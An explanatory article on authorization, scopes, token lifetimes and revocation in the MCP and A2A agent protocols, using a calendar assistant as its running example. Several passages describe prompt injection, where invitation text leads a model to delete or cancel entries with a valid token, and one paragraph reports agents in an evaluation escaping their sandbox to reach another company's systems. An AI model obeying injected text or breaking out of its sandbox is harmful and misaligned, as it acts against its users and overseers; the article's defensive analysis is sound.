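# Access control, token lifetimes and returned content in AI agent tool protocols

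## How agents call tools and what an access token does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a room, and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so each action depends on a connection between the software around the model and an outside service. Developers at first built these connections one by one. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools and data sources. In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for handing tasks from one agent to another. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has since taken over both.

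Connecting N applications to M services can take up to N × M separate connectors. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shared standard reduces this to N + M implementations. For ten applications and twenty services, that is 30 implementations instead of up to 200 connectors. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

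Everyone who adopts a standard also has to deal with what it leaves out. Anyone who connects an agent to an account has to decide who may call which tool, how long that permission lasts, how to end it, and what the agent does with the text it gets back. MCP and A2A specify part of this and leave the rest to the people who build and run the systems.

### One request, from the user to the calendar

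Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday. In MCP, the assistant application is the host. The server is the program that offers the tools, in this case one for reading calendar entries and one for changing them. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a client.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange step by step. The client requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a machine-readable specification of its inputs. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, which goes into the model's context (the text it works from) alongside the user's sentence. The model then produces a tool call, which gives the meeting, the new day and the name of the tool that moves calendar entries. The model has no direct contact with the network, so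 the host intercepts the call and passes it to the right client, which sends it to the calendar server.

The calendar server translates the call into a request to the programming interface (API) of the company that stores the calendar. The company's system changes the entry and returns a confirmation, which the server sends back as a tool result, usually text. The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and tells the user that the meeting is now on Friday.

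Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent and security policy, and only it keeps the whole conversation. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot inspect other servers. This isolation does not extend to the model's context, which combines results from the calendar, the mailbox and a web search, so text from any of them can influence the next call to any other.

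Servers can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the stdio transport). A remote server runs elsewhere, communicates over HTTP, and typically serves many clients. MCP's authorization rules cover only HTTP. A local server takes its credentials from its environment instead, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a page for Python developers, warns that token checks never run on such a server and that its security boundary is the process that launched it. The calendar server in the example is remote. A small software firm, separate from the calendar company, runs it for many users.

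### How the client gets its token

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. For example, a user might use OAuth to let a photo-printing site read an online album. In OAuth's terms, the calendar server is the resource server, which accepts tokens and decides whether to carry out a request. Another service, the authorization server, asks the user for consent and issues the tokens. It may be run by the company that runs the calendar server or by a separate identity company.

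Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a flow that starts when the client sends a request without a token. The calendar server responds with HTTP status 401 (unauthorized) and a pointer to a metadata document that identifies the authorization server. The client then fetches a second document from the authorization server, which lists the web addresses for consent and token exchange. This process, called discovery, lets an assistant connect to a server that the assistant's makers had never heard of.

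Next, the authorization server has to identify the application making the request, a step called client registration. A developer can register the client in advance. If the client and the authorization server have no prior relationship, the client can use a web address as its identifier and publish a short document there with its name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send the user back. In an older method, dynamic registration, the client registers itself on the spot. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this method as deprecated, though it still works with older authorization servers.

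The client then opens the authorization server's consent page in the user's browser. The user logs in and approves the access on that page, so the assistant never handles the password. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a single-use authorization code.

The authorization code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects against this. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string v, called the verifier, and computes a challenge c = SHA-256(v), using a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The client sends c, but not v, with the consent request, and the authorization server stores c. To redeem the code, the client must present v, which the server hashes and compares with c. A program that intercepts both the code and c still can't redeem the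 code, because it can't feasibly recover v from c.

MCP depends heavily on this exchange because of where its clients run. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, note that many are desktop or command-line programs on users' machines, which cannot reliably protect a built-in secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE. PKCE ties the code to the client that started the flow, but it does not check whether that client is trustworthy. If an attacker's client starts the flow and the user approves, that client can still exchange the code for a token.

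The client exchanges the code and the verifier for an access token, which it attaches to every later request to the calendar server. This is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with it. In the sample response in Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour.

The client may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer than the access token. The client sends it only to the authorization server, to get a new access token without asking the user again. An agent that runs overnight needs a refresh token or something similar so that, after the user consents once, it can keep making calls long after the user has closed the browser. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that long-running access has existed in companies for years and that agents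 may make it more common.

### Scope, audience and the confused deputy

An access token often contains readable fields that the authorization server has signed. The sample token in the MCP walkthrough includes its issuer, the user, an expiry time, a scope and an audience.

A scope is a label that names a kind of access the token grants. The assistant's token might carry a scope for reading calendar entries but not one for changing them. If the assistant tries to change an entry, the calendar server should respond with status 403 (forbidden) and name the scope it needs, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. How much a scope restricts an agent depends on how narrowly it is defined. The walkthrough's demonstration server, for example, has a single scope that grants access to all of its tools.

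A token's audience is the service for which the authorization server issued it, and only that service should accept the token. The client names the calendar server when it requests the token, and the calendar server must check that the token is meant for it. Without this check, the operator of an unrelated service could take a token the same user had sent to that service and use it to access the calendar server.

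The audience rule also explains why moving one meeting can take two tokens. The calendar company is not the audience of the assistant's token, so the calendar server may not forward it, and Model Context Protocol forbids this. The calendar server needs a separate token from the calendar company's authorization server, so it is both a resource server to the assistant and an OAuth client to the calendar company. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a multi-hop chain of authorization and argue that its end-to-end security is harder to reason about than that of a two-party deployment.

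A program in that middle position can become a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can exploit. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes one case. The middle server uses the same identity with the calendar company whichever assistant is connected, and the company has a record that the user once approved that identity. If the middle server does not obtain the user's consent separately for each new client, an attacker's client can use the earlier approval to reach the calendar in the user's name. To the calendar company, the request comes from a program the user approved.

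Language models add another way to mislead a deputy. In prompt injection, a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. For example, almost anyone can send a calendar invitation, and its description reaches the model as part of a tool result. If the description contains a sentence addressed to the assistant and the model acts on it, the host sends a call with a valid token, the right audience and sufficient scope. The call passes every OAuth check because OAuth governs what the client may do, regardless of why the model chose to do it.

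### Agents that call other agents

The same problems arise in A2A, which connects agents to each other, and many systems use both A2A and MCP. The A2A project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and gives the example of a car repair shop. A mechanic agent uses MCP to read a diagnostic scanner and raise the lift, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. Similarly, if Dana's employer ran a scheduling agent, the user's assistant could use A2A to ask it for a free hour on Friday, then make the change through MCP.

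An A2A exchange starts when the client agent fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a document in which the operator declares the remote agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The client agent then authenticates and sends a message. The remote agent returns either a direct reply or a task. It may pause the task to request more input or fresh credentials, and the task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Version 1.0 of A2A, which the Agentic AI Foundation calls the first stable specification, came out in March 2026.

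A2A does not issue tokens. Under the A2A project's 2025 guidance for companies, the client agent obtains its credentials outside the protocol, often through OAuth, and the remote agent must authenticate every request. Each agent authenticates the party directly before it. When a request passes through several agents or services, each acting on authority received from the one before, they form a delegation chain.

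A2A is designed for opaque execution, meaning the client agent sees what the remote agent returns but not how the remote agent produced it. Lotfi and colleagues contrast this with MCP, whose servers they describe as subordinate tool providers under the host's full control. That description is roughly right for local servers but overstates the host's control over remote ones. The host controls whether to connect and what to send, but another firm runs the calendar server, and the host cannot observe what that firm does with its own token at the calendar company. Remote MCP servers and A2A agents therefore differ less in this respect than the two architectures suggest.

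### Requirement words, gaps and flaws

Protocol specifications use certain capitalised words as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, defined them in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY, or OPTIONAL, marks a feature that an implementer can include or leave out.

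In the July 2026 revision of MCP, authorization is OPTIONAL. A server that supports it MUST check the audience of each token, and authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens. A calendar server therefore complies with the specification if it has no authorization, but not if it has authorization and skips the audience check. An authorization server whose access tokens last a month departs from a recommendation but does not break an absolute requirement.

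An implementation flaw is a failure to do what the protocol text, or a standard it adopts, requires. The skipped audience check is an implementation flaw, and the firm that runs the server can fix it. A specification gap exists where the text does not require a protection, so a fully compliant system may lack it. The month-long token is an example, because the text does not require short token lifetimes. One operator can shorten the lifetime of its own tokens, but others can still issue long-lived ones until the text changes.

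Flaws in individual servers and gaps in the specification call for different evidence. Tests of running servers find flaws, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they cannot reveal a gap that all compliant implementations inherit. Reading the specification, in turn, cannot show how many servers skip a required check.

Their own study of A2A also uses a stricter definition of compliance than usual. A party is fully compliant only if it meets every MUST and every SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard. The month-long token therefore does not count as a gap, since a fully compliant party would have followed the recommendation. The study counts only weaknesses that persist even under full compliance, so the number of "gaps" in a protocol depends a good deal on how compliance is defined.

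### What each party takes on trust

When the assistant moves the meeting to Friday, the calendar company trusts that the user authorized the request, although nobody there saw the user ask for it. The company receives a token from the calendar server and relies on that server to have checked the assistant's token and the user's consent before acting.

The user trusts that access ends when they withdraw it. In the calendar example, this requires ending at least two grants: the assistant's access to the calendar server and the calendar server's access to the calendar company. Different authorization servers may have issued these grants, and disconnecting the calendar inside the assistant does not by itself cancel either one. Revocation ends a credential's validity before it expires, but it has to take effect at each service that would otherwise keep accepting the token.

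The agent's operator, meaning whoever runs the host, trusts the model to treat returned content as data to report to the user or use in the task, and never as an order. Access tokens don't help with this, because they are sent with the request and don't verify the text that comes back. A server may declare an output schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields and types its results should have, but a hostile sentence in an invitation's description field still fits the schema because that field is meant to hold text.

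## What the specifications require for access control

Anthropic published the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Its core specification left out authentication and authorization, so each client and server had to agree on their own scheme. For example, a firm running a remote calendar server had to devise its own login, and every assistant that connected to it had to support that login. Developers therefore still had to handle logins separately for each pairing of client and server, which a shared standard is meant to avoid.

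Four revisions have followed. By the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the current text is the fifth release.

### How each revision changed the rules

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard, as the first major change in the March 2025 revision. Every client that used the framework had to use PKCE. In the main example, the MCP server was also the authorization server, and clients found the login by removing everything after the domain from the server's web address. Model Context Protocol (2025) also allowed a separate authorization server. Servers had to validate tokens, but no rule explicitly required a token to have been issued for the server that received it.

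In June 2025 the maintainers of MCP separated the roles of resource server and authorization server. An MCP server became a resource server that publishes a document naming its authorization server, which can be at any address. This lets a small firm leave logins to an identity company. But a hostile MCP server can name an authorization server that also issues tokens for the user's calendar. The client will then get a token from that authorization server and send it to the hostile server, which can use it to access the calendar if nothing in the token limits where it is valid.

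The June text therefore introduced the audience rule. Model Context Protocol (2025) states that the rule is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A malicious server can still obtain a token under the rule, but only one that works at its own address.

Audience binding depends on the authorization server, which the rule does not cover. The client must name the target and the MCP server must check the audience, but the authorization server writes the audience into the token. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to name the target whether or not the authorization server supports the feature. The July 2026 security rules from Model Context Protocol still describe audience binding as available "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorization server ignores the client's request, a calendar server, for example, can comply only by finding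 another way to verify that a token is meant for it.

The November 2025 revision changed how clients identify themselves. With dynamic registration, an authorization server issues an identifier to a program it has never encountered, under whatever name the program supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists client metadata documents as a new recommended method, and the revision reduced dynamic registration from a SHOULD to a MAY. With these documents, the client's identifier is a web address, so the authorization server can see which domain it belongs to and refuse domains it does not trust. Parecki (2025), who worked on the authorization text, described this change as fundamental.

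Metadata documents are less reliable for identifying programs on a user's own machine. A document proves control of a domain, but a desktop assistant usually receives its authorization code at a local address, and the document can't show which local program is listening there. A malicious program can present a well-known assistant's document, and the consent page will show that assistant's name. Authorization servers must display the hostname they will send the code to, and they should add a warning when it is local.

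The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol is the largest so far. It removed sessions, so each request now carries the protocol information a server needs to process it. It also formally deprecated dynamic registration, which the maintainers will remove in a later version, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Two further rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keep clients from mixing up authorization servers. A client must record which authorization server issued its registration credentials and use them only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* exempts metadata documents, because any authorization server can look them up by web address. The client must also check which authorization server sent it an authorization code, if the response names the server.

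The check on codes defends against the mix-up attack. Suppose an assistant uses an honest authorization server for the calendar and an attacker-controlled one for some other tool. The attacker tries to get the assistant to send the calendar's authorization code to the wrong server. PKCE does not help here, because the assistant sends the secret verifier along with the code. Under the new rule, the assistant records the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compares it with the issuer named in the response. If the two differ, the assistant must not redeem the code. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this type of attack as more prevalent in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

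The defence again has a weakness at the authorization server, which SHOULD include its name in the response but does not have to. If the server has not advertised the feature and omits its name, the client proceeds without the check. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, advises companies to validate the issuer now, before this becomes mandatory, but clients must already do so whenever the name is present. The maintainers expect a future revision to require authorization servers to include it.

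The authorization rules have barely changed since July. The Model Context Protocol's list of unreleased changes has one entry on authorization, a newer draft of the metadata-document standard.

### Optional to adopt, binding once adopted

All four revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) since March 2025 contain the same sentence making authorization OPTIONAL for implementations. The July 2026 revision also states, as before, that an implementation that supports authorization over HTTP SHOULD conform to the specification. Many descriptions of MCP claim that it requires remote servers to use OAuth, which is wrong about the protocol as a whole. For example, Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, wrote that the November 2025 revision had made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for servers reached over HTTP, and Latenode, another vendor, lists OAuth 2.1 with PKCE as "not optional for HTTP-based deployments".

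The specification's absolute requirements for authorization apply only to parties that have adopted the framework. Authorization servers MUST implement OAuth 2.1, for instance, and clients MUST support two methods of discovery. Because such requirements fill the rest of the page, readers can easily mistake the framework itself for mandatory. A calendar server that checks keys it issued itself instead of using the OAuth flow departs from a recommendation, which it may do for a good reason.

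An MCP server that exposes private data without a login reflects a gap in the specification. It is an implementation flaw only if the server has adopted MCP's authorization but fails to enforce it.

Local servers, by contrast, SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules. They take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the user or the host supplies at launch. The user may never see a consent page, and MCP sets no limit on what the credential allows. If the user supplies a key with full control of the calendar, the server has full control too, even if its only tool is for reading entries.

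The main safeguards for a local server apply when the user installs it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires a client that offers one-click setup to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. The guidance also recommends a sandbox to restrict the server's access to files and the network. Without a sandbox, the server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it.

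### Why a server may not forward its client's token

MCP has prohibited token passthrough since June 2025. A calendar server therefore cannot forward the assistant's token to the calendar company and needs a second token. Getting one requires a second consent page for the user and a second OAuth integration for the developer.

In most cases, forwarding works only if one of the services has skipped an audience check. The calendar server should refuse the assistant's token if it names the calendar company as its audience, and the company should refuse it if it names the calendar server. A token issued for both services would pass both checks, so the explicit ban on forwarding is needed for that case.

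The security guidance gives several reasons for the ban. Suppose the calendar server allows each assistant fifty changes an hour and blocks mass deletions. If an assistant's token also works at the calendar company, the assistant can go there directly and avoid both limits. Investigating a deletion would also be harder, because the company's logs might attribute it to a party other than the calendar server that sent the request. The calendar server, in turn, might not be able to read the token, which would leave it unable to tell its clients apart. A thief who steals a token from one service could also use it at every other service that accepts it.

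The guidance also covers a server that only relays requests and has no controls to bypass. Such a server may need controls later, and they are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

Separate tokens identify only the immediate caller to each service. The calendar company knows that the calendar server is calling, but MCP does not require the server to report which assistant made the original request. If a user has connected three assistants and one of them deletes a meeting, the company's logs may show the same caller whichever assistant deleted it.

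### One scope for reading and deleting

MCP uses scopes to limit what the holder of a token issued for a server may do there, but each server decides which scopes exist and which tools need them.

Let S be the set of scopes in a token and r(t) the set of scopes the server requires for tool t. A call to t passes the scope check if r(t) ⊆ S, meaning that the token contains every required scope. MCP specifies how a server reports r(t) when a call fails and how the client then requests more scopes, but it does not specify which scopes each tool requires.

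A calendar server might have two tools, one that reads entries and one that deletes them, and require the same scope, "calendar", for both. When a user asks what is on for Friday and approves that scope, the assistant gets a token that also permits deletion. If a sentence in an invitation then leads the model to delete an entry, the token passes the server's checks on expiry time, audience and scope. The server can therefore allow the deletion without breaking any absolute requirement in the specifications.

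Separate scopes for reading and deleting improve matters for a while:

| Call by the assistant | One scope for both tools | Two scopes, only reading approved | Two scopes, after the user has approved one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Friday's entries | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Delete the meeting that the user wants removed | Passes | Server refuses and names the missing scope | Passes |
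| Delete another entry because of text in an invitation | Passes | Server refuses and names the missing scope | Passes |

The two kinds of deletion get the same result in every column because a scope describes a type of operation, and the server has no information about whether a particular call fits what the user asked for. With two scopes, the user sees a consent page before the first deletion and can question why it appeared. But the consent is for deletion in general, and it covers later deletions for as long as the client holds a token with that scope.

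MCP's procedure for adding scopes makes this broadening routine. When a server refuses a call, the client should request S ∪ r(t), which includes every scope it requested before, so that it doesn't lose a permission another task still needs. The procedure has no step for giving up a scope when a task ends, so an assistant that has used many tools tends to hold more permissions than its current task requires.

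The initial set of scopes can also be wide. Under the Model Context Protocol, if a server does not name the scopes it needs when it first refuses a request, the client should request every scope that the server lists as supported. The specification's rationale is that general-purpose clients usually lack the knowledge to choose between scopes, so the authorization server and the user should decide. That is a fair description of clients, but the rule makes the user's protection depend on whether the server's developer kept the list short and whether the user reads the consent page.

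The security guidance recommends a short list of scopes, starting with low-risk read operations, and counts catch-all scopes among the common mistakes. It also warns servers not to rely on a token's scopes without their own authorization logic, such as checking that the user may delete a particular entry. But when a call is refused, the guidance recommends requesting related scopes that are often used together, which saves the user some prompts but gives the client more access than it needs at that moment.

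Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to label a tool, for example as read-only or destructive, which is enough to distinguish the two calendar tools. A host can use such a label to ask the user before a deletion. The authorization rules do not connect the labels to scopes, so a compliant server can label one tool read-only and the other destructive and still put both behind the same scope.

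The assistant's scopes have no effect beyond the calendar server. The server calls the calendar company with its own token, and MCP does not require the two tokens to have matching permissions. If the assistant's token is read-only but the server's token allows everything, only the server's own code enforces the read-only limit. The March 2025 text required a server that relied on a third party's login to keep a secure mapping between the third party's token and its own, and to check the status of the third party's token before honouring its own. The June 2025 authorization text dropped that passage.

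### A2A requires checks and leaves the rules to each agent

Unlike MCP, A2A makes access control mandatory. Section 13.1 of its specification requires an agent to run an authorization check on every operation. When a caller asks for a list of tasks, the agent may return only those the caller is allowed to see. The agent must verify access before it shows a task, cancels it or sends updates about it, and before it runs any database query that could reveal whether the task exists. For example, if a company's employees share a scheduling agent, an employee who guesses the number of a colleague's task should not learn that the number is in use.

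Section 13.1 of the specification leaves who may see what to "each agent's authorization model". That model might be based on individual users, roles, projects or organisations, and the agent SHOULD document it. Section 7.5 describes authorization logic as implementation-specific and says it may depend on factors including the skill requested, the action attempted, data policies and OAuth scopes. A scheduling agent that lets any authenticated employee cancel any task would arguably still comply, since its checks only have to match its own model.

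An agent also can't easily base its decision on the skill requested. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, points out that an A2A request has no field for naming a skill. An Agent Card can list the scopes that each skill requires, but the client agent sends an ordinary message, and the remote agent has to work out from the text which skill is needed. Suppose the user's assistant writes to Dana's scheduling agent, "Find us an hour on Friday and clear whatever is in the way." This may be a request to read a calendar or to cancel someone's meeting. The scheduling agent has to interpret the message before it can apply a rule, and it will often use a language model to do so.

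Access to individual tools is easier to restrict in MCP than in A2A because every MCP tool call contains the tool's name. Since July 2026 the name must also appear in an HTTP header, and a server must reject a request whose header and body don't match. A company can therefore put a gateway in front of its servers that reads only the header and blocks certain callers from using a deletion tool. A similar gateway for A2A would have no tool name to check.

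An A2A agent can also pause a task to request further authorization. Section 7.6.4 lets the implementation, the credential issuer or an extension define the scope of any permission granted.

### How much a protocol should prescribe

The argument for leaving access rules to implementers is that only they know what they are protecting. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, published by a vendor of network gateways, argues that in A2A only the server has the information about which skills, data and actions a caller may use. For example, reading an appointment in a clinic's calendar can reveal an illness, while deleting it may be a minor nuisance. In a shared meeting room's calendar, anyone may read the bookings, and the harm comes from deleting them. A protocol that ranked reading as safe and deleting as dangerous would be wrong about the clinic.

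Tabata argues that MCP needs no fundamentally new model, because companies already run OAuth and identity systems and the July 2026 changes apply long-established practices to agents. This is convincing for a company with staff whose job is to manage permissions, but less so for a person who connects an assistant to a small firm's calendar server, because that person gets whatever scopes the firm's developer defined.

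MCP standardized how agents find and call tools. Since March 2025 it has also specified how a client obtains and presents a token, although servers need not use this method. Dhamsania's objection that MCP never standardized how callers prove who they are is therefore out of date. Dhamsania is still right that MCP never standardized what callers may access, as the single calendar scope shows.

AGNTCY wants permissions to belong to a task instead of an agent, and cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in support. Agents with a legitimate assignment, to solve a security benchmark, exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. AGNTCY attributes this to giving authority to the agent instead of its task. The example only partly fits, because the agents bypassed access control when they escaped through the flaw.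 A narrower token would not have closed the flaw, but narrower credentials could have limited what the agents could do afterwards.

Some access rules could be written without any knowledge of calendars. For example, MCP could require that a tool labelled destructive never share a scope with one labelled read-only. Each server would still choose its own scopes and decide who gets them, and the clinic could restrict read access as tightly as it liked. The single "calendar" scope would then be an implementation flaw that a tester could detect by comparing labels with scopes. None of the five releases includes such a rule.

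Kale (2026) makes the opposite complaint about MCP's July 2026 revision in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, arguing that removing sessions moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. A server that needs to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking, now issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, treats the handle as a valid credential and warns that anyone who can read or insert its text can exploit it.

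A handle works as a credential only on a server that accepts it as one. Under the security guidance for the new version of MCP, servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication and SHOULD tie each handle to the user named in the verified token. If a server follows this guidance, a thief who copies a handle cannot use it there without a token for the user's account. MCP's OAuth rules never based access control on sessions either. From March 2025 on, they required a client to attach its token to every request, even within one session.

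Kale is right that developers have more to design. Each server's author now decides how to generate handles, how long to keep them and how to connect them to users. The maintainers removed clients' ability to request a list of all running tasks because they could not make it safe without sessions. They present the model's access to handles as an advantage, since the model can carry an identifier from one tool to another and reason about it.

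That same access creates a weakness that tying handles to users does not remove. Suppose the user has two unfinished bookings, one for a meeting room and one for a flight. Text in an invitation might lead the model to pass the flight's handle to a tool that cancels bookings. The token is valid and the handle belongs to the right user, so the server's access checks would not block the call.

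## What the specifications require for issuing, renewing and revoking tokens

The calendar server accepts the assistant's token only while the token is valid. The authorization server decides how long that is, and MCP sets no upper limit. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 text and its security rules have firm requirements for storing and presenting a token, fewer for renewing one, and none for cancelling one early:

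| Stage | Rule in MCP | Strength | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens; no maximum lifetime | SHOULD | MCP |
| Storage | Clients and servers store tokens securely | MUST | MCP, with details from OAuth 2.1 |
| Use | Clients send the token in a header with every request | MUST | OAuth 2.1, restated in MCP |
| Use | Servers validate the token and its audience | MUST | OAuth 2.1 and its extension for naming a target |
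| Renewal | Authorization servers may issue a refresh token | Issuer's choice | OAuth 2.1 |
| Renewal | Authorization servers rotate the refresh tokens of public clients | MUST | OAuth 2.1, narrowed by MCP |
| Expiry | Servers answer an expired token with status 401 | MUST | MCP |
| Revocation | Authorization servers offer a revocation endpoint | No rule | Separate OAuth standard, RFC 7009 |
| Revocation | Servers ask the issuer whether a token is still valid | No rule | Separate OAuth standard, RFC 7662 |

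Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, client agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol, so a credential's lifetime and how the client renews it depend on the issuer.

### How long a token lasts and where it can leak

MCP does not define how long a "short-lived" access token should last. Arcade.dev, a company that builds tool connections for agents, says 15 minutes to an hour is typical.

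A token's lifetime limits how long it can carry an outdated permission. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) explain in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* that OAuth evaluates access policies only when the authorization server creates a token. After that, the resource server only has to validate the token, so it doesn't need to keep its own copy of the policies or call a central policy server on each request. If an employer withdraws a worker's right to edit a shared calendar at 12:10, a token issued at 12:00 still lists that right, and the calendar server may keep allowing edits until the token expires.

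The storage rule covers tokens that a server has cached or logged as well as those the client keeps. MCP also bans access tokens from URL query strings, which often end up in logs. A2A is less strict, since an agent that uses API keys can ask for the key in a header, a cookie or the query string.

### Renewal and the July 2026 clarification

When an access token expires, the client can use a refresh token, if it has one, or send the user back to the consent page. Before July 2026, many MCP clients had no refresh token because they had never requested one.

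OAuth 2.1 alone gives a client no standard way to request a refresh token, so the authorization server decides whether to issue one based on the client's registration data and the server's own policy. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, has a scope called "offline_access" for requesting refresh tokens, and some authorization servers issue them only to clients that request this scope. *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance* (Dawson, 2026) reports that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, were not requesting the scope, because it was unclear whether a given authorization server supported or expected it.

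Arcade.dev, where the clarification's contributor works, reports that users could sign in and make a successful tool call on the first day. The next morning, the connection failed because the client needed a refresh token it had never received.

Under the new rules, a client that wants refresh tokens SHOULD state in its registration data that it can use them. It MAY also request "offline_access" if the authorization server lists that scope, but it MUST NOT assume that it will receive a refresh token. MCP servers SHOULD NOT list the scope among their own requirements. A calendar server, for example, does not need the assistant to have lasting access, so the request concerns only the assistant and the authorization server.

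Dawson rejected a rule that authorization servers always issue refresh tokens, since some clients cannot store them safely. The proposal also leaves guidance for authorization servers to the OAuth and OpenID Connect texts, which creates a gap. Clients describe their own abilities, so a malicious client can claim to support refresh tokens to get long-lived access. The proposal's security discussion says authorization servers may use a "risk-based assessment step", for example with a list of trusted domains, but it refers to the proposal's rules for that step, and they do not include one.

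Arcade.dev ran a service, watched real clients connect to it, and found that token renewal did not work. A reader of MCP and its adopted standards could easily have missed this, because OAuth had documented refresh tokens for years. The new guidance is mostly optional, and its publication does not show that clients have adopted it.

A refresh token lasts longer than an access token, which makes it more valuable to a thief. MCP therefore requires rotation for public clients, which cannot keep a secret and include many desktop assistants. Each time the client uses a refresh token, the authorization server issues a new one and stops accepting the old one. If a thief and the real client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a used token, and the authorization server can then end the grant. According to Logto's *What is OAuth 2.1?*, OAuth 2.1 also allows an alternative to rotation,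 in which the authorization server issues a sender-constrained refresh token that works only for a caller that proves it holds a particular key.

Rotation can miss a theft if the real client stops renewing its tokens. After a user uninstalls the assistant, for example, a thief with the last refresh token can keep renewing access without the two ever presenting the same token. Each renewal under rotation also produces another refresh token, so access can continue for years unless the authorization server imposes a limit.

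### Cancelling a token before it expires

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a client can cancel a token before it expires. The client sends a token it no longer needs to a revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server. The server checks that the token belongs to that client and invalidates it. Implementations MUST support revoking refresh tokens and SHOULD support revoking access tokens.

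The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorization rules on ten listed standards. The list omits RFC 7009, which defines token revocation, and RFC 7662, which defines introspection, a way for a resource server to check with the authorization server whether a token is still active. An authorization server can therefore comply with MCP without offering a revocation endpoint, and a resource server, such as a calendar server, can comply without ever checking a token with its issuer. An authorization server may still offer both features.

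Revoking a token changes the issuer's records, but that change must also reach the calendar server. Some access tokens are references that the calendar server must look up at the authorization server each time, so revocation can take effect at the next lookup. Others are self-contained, with signed fields that the calendar server can check on its own. For these, Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation needs an extra exchange between the two servers. No standard for that exchange existed in 2013, though introspection later provided one. Hardt and colleagues still leave the exchange to extensions.

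MCP requires servers to return a 401 response to an invalid token, but a server cannot apply this rule to a token the user has revoked if it has no way to detect the revocation.

The client sends the revocation request, typically after the user logs out or uninstalls the client. MCP does not require an assistant's "disconnect" button to trigger this request. If the authorization server responds that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists, so an assistant that displays "disconnected" at that point is wrong.

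Users who distrust the assistant should not have to rely on it to cancel its own access. They need a page at the authorization server that lists current grants and lets them revoke those grants. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention that an authorization server might show such a list, but neither their standard nor MCP requires it.

Revoking one token does not always revoke the others from the same grant. When a client revokes a refresh token, an authorization server that supports access-token revocation SHOULD also invalidate the access tokens from that grant. When the client revokes only an access token, the server MAY leave the refresh token in place.

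### A token revoked at 12:10

Suppose an authorization server issues an access token at 12:00 that lasts 60 minutes. At 12:10 the user notices that the agent is deleting meetings and revokes its access. The agent keeps making one call every ten seconds. How many more calls succeed depends on how the calendar server checks the token:

| Lifetime and check | Last moment of acceptance | Time after revocation | Further calls |
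|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, signature and expiry only | 13:00 | 50 minutes | About 300 |
| 60 minutes, introspection with answers cached for 30 seconds | 12:10:30 | At most 30 seconds | About 3 |
| 5 minutes, signature and expiry only | 12:15 | At most 5 minutes | About 30 |

Let L be the token's lifetime, a its age at revocation and c how long the server caches an answer from the issuer. After revocation, a server that checks only the token's signature and expiry accepts it for another L − a. A server that uses introspection accepts it for at most c or L − a, whichever is shorter. This limit assumes that the revocation reaches every machine in the authorization service at once. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that it may reach some machines later than others, which adds to the delay.

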